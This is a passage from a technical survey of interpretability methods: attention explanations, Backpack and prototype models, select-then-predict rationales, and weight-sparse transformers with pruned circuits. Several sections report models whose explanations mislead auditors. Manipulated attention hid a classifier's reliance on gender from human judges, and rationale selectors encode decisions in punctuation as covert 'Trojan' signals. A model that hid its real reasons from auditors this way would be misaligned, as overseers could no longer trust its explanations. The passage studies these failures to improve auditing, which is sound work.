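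| Attention directly on word embeddings | 99.2% → 0.8% | 100% → 99.2% | 66.8% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 96.8% → under 0.000001% | 100% → 100% | 63.3% |
| BERT, average over heads | 80.8% → under 0.001% | 100% → 99.9% | 72.8% |

The penalised models must still use the pronouns, because no model came close to that accuracy without them. But the models did not always keep their accuracy. When the team put an irrelevant sentence next to a movie review and forbade attention to the review, the two smaller models lost much of their accuracy, while BERT lost almost none.

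The models got around the penalty in different ways. When the team set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero after training, the LSTM was still over 99% accurate because it had copied the information to neighbouring positions. The embedding model's accuracy fell to about 50%. It couldn't copy information, so it had made the pronouns' embeddings much longer, and a tiny weight then multiplied a huge vector. Measuring ‖αₜvₜ‖ should reveal the effect of these longer embeddings, but it can't reveal the LSTM's copying.

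Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students the attention weights of models that distinguish surgeons from other physicians. All the models were about 96% accurate and relied on gender. With ordinary attention, the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With manipulated attention, the figure was 0%. The students rated the manipulated explanations 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. The sample was very small, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

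### Which kind of explanation

Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful account of which words were responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that, by that standard, their adversarial models should make researchers hesitate before treating attention as the one true account. But they point out that some authors use "explanation" for any plausible reconstruction of a decision. Several reconstructions can be acceptable at once, so finding a second one doesn't discredit the first, and the proper test is to ask people. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring model uses gender needs a faithful explanation, and experiments by Pruthi and colleagues show that a model can still be using gender when its attention on "she" is low.

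Most of this evidence comes from small classifiers, as *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) adds a similar result for language models that write text. It studied why a model told not to use a word sometimes uses it anyway. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word received an average attention of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and "Do not" received 0.006 both times, so these averages don't explain why the model failed.

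Researchers have tried to repair attention by making it sparse, training it to match human judgements or tying it more closely to individual words. Neely and colleagues list such attempts and cite Bastings and Filippova, who asked in 2020 why researchers should bother when attribution methods designed to measure a word's importance already exist. Attention can also be used more modestly, as a guess to be tested. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws relevant to a court case, removes the most-attended sentences and checks whether the prediction changes. Wang and colleagues likewise used interventions to support their interpretation of attention heads in GPT-2.

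### Fixed meanings for every word

Mixing would stop being a problem if attention blended vectors that belonged to one word each. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, built a language model this way. Every word x in its vocabulary has 16 sense vectors C(x)₁, …, C(x)₁₆, which are the same in every text. The output at position i is

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σ_ℓ α_ℓij C(xⱼ)_ℓ,

where j runs over the words so far, ℓ over their senses, and no weight α is negative. The logit for a next word y is the dot product of oᵢ with y's output vector E_y, so each sense contributes exactly α_ℓij (C(xⱼ)_ℓ · E_y).

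A reader can inspect a sense by listing the words whose logits it raises most. For "science", sense 3 promotes "fiction" and "denial", sense 7 "replication", and sense 10 "settled". These senses aren't dictionary meanings, and nobody assigned them. Some sense numbers play a similar role for many words. Sense 3 often promotes the next piece of text, and sense 12 promotes related words.

Since the weights are never negative, a sense that favours "he" over "she" in one sentence can't favour "she" in another, so editing that sense pushes in a known direction everywhere. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of words such as "nurse" and "CEO" carried a gender stereotype. They measured the bias on prompts like "My CEO said that" by comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she" and dividing the larger by the smaller, so 1 means no bias.

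| Model | Average ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | 7.02 |
| The same, with a gender direction removed from the profession's embedding | 6.72 |
| Backpack | 4.34 |
| Backpack, sense 10 of the profession removed | 2.88 |
| Backpack, share of sense 10 removed tuned for each profession | 2.16 |

Removing one sense eliminates 44% of the excess over 1, though much bias remains elsewhere. The Backpack was also less biased to begin with, for reasons the researchers can't explain, and the prompts were simple, with one profession each. In a more informal demonstration, they replaced the "Apple" component of every sense of "MacBook" with "HP", and the model wrote about HP's MacBook.

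The Backpack's main drawback is its size. The largest Backpack has 170 million parameters and performs about as well as a transformer with 124 million. Their perplexities on held-out web text were 20.1 and 20.2, where a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The Backpack did better on a test of long-range dependencies (37.5% against 34.9%) and worse on a test of grammar (76.3% against 81.9%). It also took longer to train. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applied the design to Chinese. Hewitt and colleagues didn't establish whether it works at much larger scales.

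The readable sum doesn't show how the model sets the weights. A full 124-million-parameter transformer computes them, and it is as hard to interpret as any other transformer. In "The film was not good, so I", the words "not" and "good" have the same senses as they would in a glowing review, so the transformer has to detect the negation and put its weight on senses that suit a disappointed viewer. A reader can see which senses get the weight but not how the transformer detected the negation. The exact contributions also don't predict the effect of deleting "not", because the deletion would change all the other weights too.

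Interpreting a sense by its top few words is also only approximate, since each sense raises or lowers the logit of every word in the vocabulary. Gao and colleagues add that sums of fixed senses may be unable to express some interactions between words. Hewitt and colleagues' own answer to whether Backpacks are inherently interpretable is "No, but we believe no architecture is".

### Channels in place of attention

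*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) presents ProtoT, a model that uses prototypes in place of self-attention. Each layer has 32 prototypes, which are learned vectors labelled P₁ to P₃₂, and each prototype controls a channel that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

1. It divides each earlier token's state xⱼ among the channels, with shares wⱼₖ = softmaxₖ(xⱼ·Pₖ/τ_w) that sum to one over the 32 prototypes.
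2. It averages what each channel has received, giving less weight to older tokens:
 Mᵢₖ = Σ_{j<i} βₖ^{i−j} wⱼₖ V(xⱼ) / Σ_{j<i} βₖ^{i−j} wⱼₖ.
3. It decides how much the current token takes from each channel, rᵢₖ = softmaxₖ(W(xᵢ)·Pₖ/τ_r), and outputs U(Σₖ rᵢₖMᵢₖ).

U, V and W are learned linear maps, and the two τ's control how sharp the selection between channels is. βₖ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly a token's influence fades in channel k. At 0.9, the influence halves about every 6.6 steps. Channels where influence fades quickly tended to respond to repetitive material such as punctuation and function words. Averaging unrelated things in one channel blurs them together, so the researchers expected training to give each channel a recognisable subject.

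The largest ProtoT is small by current standards, with 12 layers and hidden states of 512 numbers. The researchers trained it on about 339,000 web documents and compared it with a LLaMA-style transformer and two other designs whose computation, like ProtoT's, grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

| | ProtoT | LLaMA-style | Mamba | DeltaNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 29.5 | 25.8 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
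| GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks | 67.6 | 71.6 | 68.6 | 64.5 |
| Rating of generated text by a language model | 1021 | 975 | 1042 | 962 |

A small ProtoT also made poor use of long texts. Its perplexity rose from 80.7 to 83.0 as the context grew from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, while the transformer's fell slightly.

Yordanov and colleagues tested whether the channels have recognisable subjects. They collected the ten sequences that most activated each prototype and used GPT-5.1 to look for a common theme. They did the same for the transformer's attention heads, for features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the transformer, and for random sets of sentences.

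| | Clarity of the main theme (1–10) | Sequences with that theme (1–10) | Number of themes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prototypes | 6.5 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Autoencoder features with the most variable activity | 5.9 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Attention heads | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Random sentences | 3.2 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Prototypes score better than attention heads, but they average almost four themes each, which means many channels have no single subject. Their lead over the autoencoder is small. The scores also cover only the texts that activate a prototype most strongly, and Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders with random parts score almost as well as trained ones on a similar measure.

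Interventions are a stricter test. The researchers blocked single channels and measured the relative change in the probability of a related word. Blocking a channel in layer 5 that responds to texts about New Zealand lowered the probability of "Zealand" by an average of 10% across four sentences, and by 21.5% at most. Overall perplexity hardly changed, so blocking it did little damage to the model's other predictions.

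The evidence for a "female" channel in layer 9 is much weaker. Blocking this channel lowered the probability of "women" by 16.6%, from 3.2% to about 2.7%, in the one sentence that the researchers had picked because it activated the channel most strongly. In the other four sentences, the changes ranged from −2.3% to +3.5% and averaged close to zero.

The results for COVID are weaker still. In each of three training runs, the researchers found a prototype that responds most strongly to text about the pandemic. Blocking that prototype's channel changed the probability of "COVID" by less than 1% on average within each model. The published summary reports an average fall of 4.5%, but that figure uses the most negative of the three models' results for each sentence. In one model, blocking the channel raised the probability by 27% in one sentence and lowered it by 22% in another. A prototype's activity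 can thus show that a text is about COVID without the model relying on that channel to predict the word. Elazar and colleagues found the same gap between what a probe can read and what BERT uses.

Much of ProtoT also remains as hard to interpret as an ordinary transformer. The shares wⱼₖ show which channel a token's state enters, but the channel carries an unlabelled list of numbers. After the first layer, that state already mixes information from earlier tokens, so a large share at "good" may reflect the "not" before it, as in Jain and Wallace's LSTM. Between one set of channels and the next, every layer also has an ordinary non-linear network that the prototypes don't explain.

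## Models that select the words they use before predicting

Attention gives every word some weight, and a word's vector may already contain information from its neighbours. A select-then-predict model instead uses one network to read the text and pick a few words, and a second network to predict the label from those words alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced this design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* and called the selected words the rationale. The model trains on the same labelled texts as an ordinary classifier, with no rationales marked in them.

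### A selector and a predictor

In the main experiment, the model reads a beer review and predicts a rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

1. The selector (the paper's "generator") reads the whole review and computes, for each word t, the probability of keeping it.
2. It draws a mask z from these probabilities, where zₜ is 1 for a kept word and 0 for a dropped one.
3. The predictor (the paper's "encoder") receives only the kept words and outputs a rating ŷ.
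4. Training adjusts both networks to lower the expected value of

 cost = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|,

 where y is the true rating.

The λ₁ term penalizes each kept word. The λ₂ term penalizes each switch between kept and dropped words, which discourages scattered fragments. In a ten-word review, the penalty is 3λ₁ + 2λ₂ for keeping words 4, 5 and 6, and 3λ₁ + 6λ₂ for keeping words 2, 5 and 8. With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, values that Lei and colleagues used, the penalties are 0.0021 and 0.0045. Differences of this size matter because their best network for full reviews had a mean squared error of 0.0087.

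Discrete selection is hard to train. A word is either in or out, so a tiny change to the selector's weights usually leaves the mask as it was, and gradient descent has no slope to follow. Trying every mask is impossible, since a review of average length (145 words) has more than 10⁴³ of them. Lei and colleagues therefore sample a few masks and average

cost(z) · ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ,

where θ stands for the selector's weights and p(z | x) for the probability of drawing mask z for text x. Stepping against this gradient makes expensive masks less likely and cheap ones more likely, but the estimate is noisy.

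The two networks also have to learn from each other, since the selector learns which words matter only from how well the predictor does, and the predictor sees only the words the selector passes to it. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, call this a "chicken and egg" problem. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, trained such a model five times on movie-review sentences, changing only the random seed, and its F1 ranged from 0.49 to 0.83.

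In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) replaced the sampled masks with ones that gradients can pass through, and got lower errors on the beer reviews. Many recent models use a related method called Gumbel-softmax. The version Dai and Goebel use gives the predictor a hard mask but computes the gradient as if the mask were a smooth function of the selector's output.

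### Finding the right part of a beer review

Beer reviewers rate appearance, smell and palate separately, but the ratings tend to rise and fall together, so a model could predict the smell rating from a sentence about taste. To prevent this, Lei and colleagues trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings were less correlated. They tested the rationales on 994 reviews in which people had marked the aspect each sentence describes. Precision is the percentage of selected words that fall in sentences about the right aspect.

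| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector, each word chosen independently | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Selector, choices depend on earlier ones | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

All the methods selected 13–14% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects. The selector clearly outperformed attention, and the predictions were nearly as accurate as those from full reviews. But precision measures only whether the selected words are about the right aspect, so a rationale consisting of the word "appearance" would score 100% without showing whether the reviewer liked the appearance.

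Lei and colleagues also tried the method on finding similar questions in a forum about the Ubuntu operating system. Using about 12% of each question's body text, the model reached a mean average precision of 54.6, compared with 53.0 using the whole body. The score was 60.0 using the questions' titles, which people write as summaries.

### What the mask guarantees

The predictor computes its output only from the selected words, so an unselected word can't directly affect the prediction. This holds however complicated the predictor is, and no attention visualization provides a comparable guarantee.

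The selector reads the whole text, so any word can affect the prediction by changing which other words the selector keeps. The predictor may also ignore some of the words it receives. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their own version of the design can't readily show why the selector chose a rationale or how the predictor used it. Researchers often overstate the design's guarantee. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that unselected input doesn't contribute to the prediction, and *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the design as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification.

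### A comma that means "positive"

These gaps allow the selector to make the decision itself and pass it on in code. Suppose it has learned to recognise sentiment and handles two reviews like this:

| Review | Word kept | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plot was thin, but I loved it. | , | positive |
| The cast was good, but I hated it. | . | negative |

Both reviews contain a comma and a full stop, so neither mark indicates sentiment by itself. The marks come to indicate sentiment only because the selector keeps the comma in positive reviews and the full stop in negative ones, and the predictor learns this association. Changing "loved" to "hated" in the first review would flip the prediction, although neither word reaches the predictor.

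The training loss does not discourage this. Keeping the comma adds λ₁ + 2λ₂ to the loss, the same as keeping "loved". Keeping the full stop adds λ₂ less than keeping "hated", because the full stop ends the text and so adds only one switch. When the sentiment needs two words, as in "not good", keeping a comma in the middle of the text adds λ₁ less than keeping both words.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, named this failure degeneration and found signs of it in the original model. They trained the model on sentences about a beer's appearance, allowing only short rationales, and it tended to select colours. One positive review described the beer's dark colour, then its "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", but the model selected only the colour. Most of these reviews begin with a colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal "positive" and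 others to signal "negative". The model's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for prediction from the full text. Drinkers may prefer some colours, though, so the example suggests degeneration but doesn't prove it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call such rationales Trojan explanations, because they carry information in a form the reader doesn't expect. To look for this information, they trained a new classifier to predict a model's decisions from the mask alone, without any of the words. For Lei and colleagues' design, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time on movie reviews (guessing gives 50%) and 41.4% on four news topics (guessing gives 25%). On reports of medical trials it did no better than guessing. Counts of punctuation marks and capital letters in the rationale, together with its length, predicted 57.8% of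 the movie-review decisions, compared with 51.2% for the same counts from the full text.

Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the presence of a signal does not prove that the model uses it, which is also true of probes. A selector that chooses words only for their meaning could produce some of the same pattern if, for example, disappointed reviewers tend to give their verdict later in the text.

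A code made of commas looks odd, but Jacovi and Goldberg describe a worse case that would look sensible. A fictional review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it decides that the review is negative and passes "disappointed" to the predictor. The reader would see an understandable mistake about one word and miss the prejudice that caused it. A selector trained to imitate human rationales might do this, because people avoid giving prejudiced reasons.

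### An adversary for the leftover words

If the rationale is a code, the informative words are still in the text that the selector left out. Yu and colleagues therefore added a third network that tries to predict the label from the leftover words. The selector's training cost then includes

max(0, L_p − L_c + h),

where L_p is the predictor's loss on the selected words, L_c is the third network's loss on the leftover ones, and h is a margin. The selector avoids this charge only if the leftover words are worse for prediction by at least h. In the comma example, "loved" is still in the leftover text, so L_c is low and the charge is high. The requirement is a form of comprehensiveness, here imposed during training.

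They tried the adversary on the original model and on an "introspective" one, whose selector first predicts the label from the full text and then chooses words to match. This makes a code especially easy, because the selector already has a label to encode. The table gives accuracy on sentences about a beer's appearance and on a second task, classifying how two nouns in a sentence are related.

| Model | Beer, selected words | Beer, leftover words | Relations, selected words | Relations, leftover words |
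| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random selection | 74.3 | 83.1 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| Original | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
| Original with adversary | 82.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 30.9 |
| Introspective | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |
| Introspective with adversary | 85.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 29.1 |

The introspective model without an adversary gives the best evidence of hidden signalling in these experiments. On beer reviews, predictions from its selected words are 87.0% accurate, compared with 87.1% from the full text, yet the words it leaves out predict sentiment better than those left out by a random selection. If the selected words carried the sentiment, removing them should have made the remaining text less predictive than random removal does. Adding the adversary lowers accuracy from the unselected words by 12 points on beer reviews and by more than 27 on relations.

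On beer reviews, however, two people who saw only the words left out by the introspective model with an adversary still guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time, which is well above chance. The figure for the original model was 63.5%. The adversary also checks only what the selector leaves out, so a selector could pass on every informative word along with a comma that determines the prediction.

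### Letting a diagnostic method choose

Jain and colleagues removed the opportunity to develop a code by training the parts separately. Their pipeline, FRESH, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts.
2. Score each word with a diagnostic method, such as gradients or attention weights, and keep a fixed share of the words. These can be the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage.
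3. Train a new classifier that only ever sees the kept words.

FRESH combines the two approaches to explanation. The new classifier receives only the selected words, so its predictions are guaranteed to depend on them alone, even if the scores explain the first classifier poorly. This guarantee doesn't extend to the first classifier, which FRESH doesn't explain, so the method can't help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

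The table gives F1 when each method keeps its highest-scoring words. Every network is a version of BERT.

| | Movie-review sentences | News topics | Medical trials | Long movie reviews | Reading questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of words kept | 20% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Lei and colleagues' design | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
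| FRESH with attention | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| FRESH with gradients | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

Attention weights work well for choosing words, although their use as an explanation is disputed. The new classifier loses almost no accuracy on long reviews, but its error nearly doubles on single sentences, from 10 to 19 points. FRESH also varied less between training runs than the jointly trained model. The jointly trained model tended to select everything or nothing, so the researchers had to force its rationales to the required length.

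Jain and colleagues then asked people to label 100 texts per task from the rationales alone. Participants labelled 92% of the movie reviews correctly from FRESH's continuous passages, 84% from random passages of the same length, and 99% from passages that people had marked. On the reading questions, the figures were 69%, 65% and 87%, so FRESH's rationales helped little more than random text did.

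Separate training reduces hidden signalling but doesn't rule it out. The selector gets no feedback from the new classifier, so the two can't learn a code together. But the first classifier was trained on the labels, and its scores can depend on the label it predicts. In Jacovi and Goldberg's test, the mask alone predicted 54.2% of FRESH's decisions on movie reviews, much less than the 69.1% for joint training. On medical trials it predicted 38.9%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The "Iran" problem also remains, because the first classifier may base its decision on one word and give another a high score.

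Jacovi and Goldberg's own solution is to have the model predict from the full text before any words are selected. The selector then looks for words that support the prediction, and the same predictor must reach the same answer from those words alone. The selection can't cause the decision, because the model has already made it, and accuracy doesn't suffer. But the selected words are no longer the prediction's only input, only evidence for it, so the method is close to a diagnostic one. It also shares a weakness with sufficiency tests: Hase and colleagues showed that random search can easily find fragments that reproduce a prediction.

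### Correlations that the selector adds

Recent work treats the comma problem as a spurious correlation that the model itself creates, even in clean data. Liu and colleagues trained a selector to keep about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these arbitrary fragments still reached about 95% accuracy. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little recognisable sentiment. The 95% did not carry over to new reviews, so the first predictor had overfitted to accidental patterns rather than learned a working code. The experiment shows how readily a predictor fits meaningless patterns, which joint training could then reinforce.

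Their fix adds an attacker, a second selector that searches each review for words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned to treat a comma as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select a comma in a negative one. The predictor then learns to rate the attacker's selections as equally likely to be positive or negative. Genuine sentiment words mostly keep their effect on the prediction, because a word like "loved" is rarer in negative reviews than a comma.

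On beer appearance, with about 10% of words selected, the repair raised the F1 for overlap with human-marked rationales from 48.8 to 57.8. On hotel service, the F1 rose from 33.5 to 47.1, while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%. The unrepaired hotel model was therefore highly accurate even though the words it selected were mostly not the ones people marked. The text experiments used a single random seed, but overlap improved in every comparison.

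Larger networks do not solve the problem. One earlier method, in which the selector and predictor share part of their network, had an overlap of 50.8 on beer appearance when built with small recurrent networks and 26.4 when built with BERT. The BERT version had no penalty for fragments, which may account for some of the difference.

Dai and Goebel reject overlap with human choices as a standard for judging rationales. If a model has learned from biased data to diagnose cancer from a hospital's name, a faithful rationale should show the name, but it would score worse against a doctor's markings for doing so. They instead measure accuracy at a fixed rationale length. On movie reviews, BERT reaches 91.2% accuracy from about 10% of the text, compared with 91.4% from all of it. But a comma code would also preserve accuracy, and Dai and Goebel concede that covert signalling remains possible. A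 more direct check than either measure would be to change the unselected words, as in the "loved" example, and see whether the prediction changes.

Dai and Goebel's main contribution is to have a large model teach smaller ones which words to select and what to predict. This raised the accuracy of a very small BERT from 86.3% to 89.2%, which is higher than the 87.7% it reached when given full reviews. They expect the teacher's rationales to leave students less freedom to invent codes, though a student would presumably copy a code the teacher had already learned.

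The gaps left by dropped words can also give the predictor information. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a café's profit from the temperature and the sales of various drinks. If the selector blanks out the temperature only on warm days, the predictor can use the blank as a sign that the day was warm. The explanation then omits temperature even though the prediction depends on it. *Hide&Seek* fills the gaps with random values drawn from the data, so that the predictor can't recognise a blank. This prevented leakage in the paper's experiments, which used tables, images and genetic data. Text would be a harder test, because a random word in the middle of a sentence is usually easy to spot.

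Researchers in this area have used large language models mainly for comparison. Liu and colleagues report that their small models select words about as well as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and sometimes better. They also suggest, but did not test, using small rationale models to remove irrelevant or harmful material from the texts used to fine-tune large models.

*Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) applies the design to a task where making a prediction for the wrong reason could matter a great deal. A group of teacher models labels the sentences in each report that are evidence for particular features of the case, and a smaller model learns to find such sentences. A separate classifier then predicts the outcome from those sentences, either alone or together with the full report. Because the smaller model is trained to find evidence rather than to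 help the classifier, it has less opportunity than a jointly trained selector to encode the outcome in its choice of sentences.

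## Training a model with few connections

A select-then-predict model controls which words reach the predictor, but the predictor's connections are still as hard to follow as any other network's. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself easier to follow by training language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few entries of the hidden state, so a person has few connections to trace. Spreading one concept over many entries, as happens in superposition, would use too many of the model's few connections.

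### Zeroing all but the largest weights

The models resemble GPT-2 in design and learn to predict Python code. At each training step, an ordinary gradient update changes the weights. The training program then keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if six weights are 0.9, −0.05, 0.3, −0.7, 0.1 and 0.02 after an update, and the program keeps two, it keeps 0.9 and −0.7. The next update still applies to the weights set to zero, so the program can keep one of them later if the update moves it far enough from zero.

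Every weight may be nonzero at the start of training. The share allowed to be nonzero then falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Gao and colleagues also allow only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero at most points in the network. They keep one dense part, a table that adjusts the logits based only on the latest token. The table is easy to interpret, and it stores which tokens often follow each other, so the sparse weights don't need to.

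### Cutting out a circuit

A sparse model can still have millions of nonzero weights, far too many to read. The team therefore wrote 20 small Python tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each task on its own. In one task, the model must choose whether ".add" or "+=" follows a variable's name, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

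The parts are very small. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head (a single entry of its query, key or value vector), or one read from or write to an entry of the hidden state. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To choose the nodes, the researchers give each node i a trainable number τᵢ and replace its activation xᵢ with

xᵢ′ = xᵢ if τᵢ > 0, and the average of xᵢ over the training text otherwise.

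They leave the model's weights alone and adjust the τ's to minimise

task loss + c · (number of nodes kept).

They then take the smallest circuit whose task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the correct token (−ln 0.86 ≈ 0.15). The circuit keeps the same nodes for every prompt and position, so it describes the whole task, whereas an attribution graph covers a single prompt. The procedure also rescales the pruned model's final logits, but the team isn't sure this is justified in general.

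### Closing a string

A Python string must close with the same type of quote that opened it, single or double. The circuit for matching the quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the token that opens the string. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query is always positive, so the last token attends to the opening quote and ignores the text in between.
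3. The head copies the second signal to the last token. A positive value raises the logit of the double quote, and a negative value raises that of the single quote.

Gao and colleagues checked whether the query is constant by replacing it with a fixed number throughout the training text. This raised the model's loss by less than a fifth as much as setting the query to zero did. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The researchers are optimistic that someone could find such a circuit just by following the weights, without choosing a task first.

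### Counting brackets

A second task is to decide whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. The embedding marks each opening bracket. One attention head attends almost equally to every token so far and averages these marks, and the model uses the average as a measure of nesting depth. A second head promotes the double bracket when the average exceeds a threshold.

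If b of the n tokens are opening brackets, the average is b/n. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. After 20 tokens, one opening bracket gives 0.05 and two give 0.10, so the threshold separates the two cases. After 40 tokens, two opening brackets give 0.05, so the model will probably close a nested list with one bracket instead of two.

The researchers tested this prediction on the unpruned model, which did fail on long nested lists. Its errors followed the value of the hidden-state entry that stores the average. The circuit also implies that stray opening brackets before a flat list should make the model close it with two brackets, and a code comment containing such brackets had that effect. These are good tests because a circuit that only reproduced the model's answers on the task would not necessarily predict its mistakes on new inputs. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on the long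 lists. They may compute an average too, though a different mechanism could cause the same failures.

The diagram omits 283 edges that connect its channels to the rest of the network. The team also removed 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that seemed redundant, along with another 1,217 edges, and rescaled two activations to compensate. Each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time to interpret. The team interpreted circuits for three tasks, which it chose because their circuits looked simple.

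### Smaller circuits at a high price

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicts code equally well. The circuits also seem necessary, because ablating one while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damages performance on its task.

Setting more weights to zero in a model of a given size makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and in November 2026 the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as an open problem.

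Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of comparable ability. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units built for this and about 60 trillion in all its others. Scattered nonzero weights use the fast units poorly, and part of the gradient calculation stays dense. Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers argue that even purpose-built hardware couldn't close it.

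They therefore don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, leogao (2025) says the main hope is to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, from which researchers could learn how such models work in general. A later post from the project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes having to train a new model as a downside, which the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

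### Bridges to an ordinary model

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents the work as a complement to post-hoc analysis and proposes extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. In a first attempt, the researchers train a sparse model alongside a finished dense one and connect the two with "bridges". Before every attention layer and every MLP, one learned map translates the dense model's hidden state into the sparse model's, and another translates back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrid runs, which start in one model and switch to the other through a bridge, for matching the dense model's predictions.

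A researcher can then find a readable channel in the sparse model and use it to change the dense one. If the channel has activation a on the current prompt and a′ on a contrasting prompt, the change to the dense model's hidden state is

s (a′ − a) r,

where r is the bridge's direction for that channel and s, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. In a four-layer dense model reading a string that opened with a double quote, moving the quote-type channel towards its single-quote value steeply raised the probability of a single quote. A second experiment concerned whether a line of code ends in a colon, and the effect was weaker. With two hand-picked channels in a small model, this is only preliminary evidence that the sparse model computes in the same way as the dense one.

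### A circuit for a nonsense task

All the circuit sizes depend on the pruning method, which searches for any small set of nodes that gives the right answers. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested whether the model uses the circuits that pruning finds. Working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Drori trained two-layer models on short stories and pruned them on three language tasks.

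The original result mostly held. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks. On the third task, two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, but the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

Drori then pruned a model on a nonsense task it had no reason to have learned. The target was "is" after "when leo went to the woods," and "when" after the same words with "rita" in place of "leo". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, with "he" and "she" as the targets, needed about 10 nodes. The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, but anyone who looked only at the nonsense circuit's size and accuracy would conclude that the model contains a mechanism for a rule that doesn't exist.

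The circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attends equally to every token and still works, because the only value channels left are close to zero except on names. Pruning also changed what some nodes responded to. One was positive on male names in the full model and negative on female names after pruning. Another tracked the gender of the first name in the pruned model, but its final activation in the full model didn't depend on that name.

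The last test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so two different rules gave the right answer:

| Start of the sentence | Rule 1: gender of the first name | Rule 2: opposite of the second name's gender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him |
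| when rita was at the house, alex hugged | her | her |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged | him | her |

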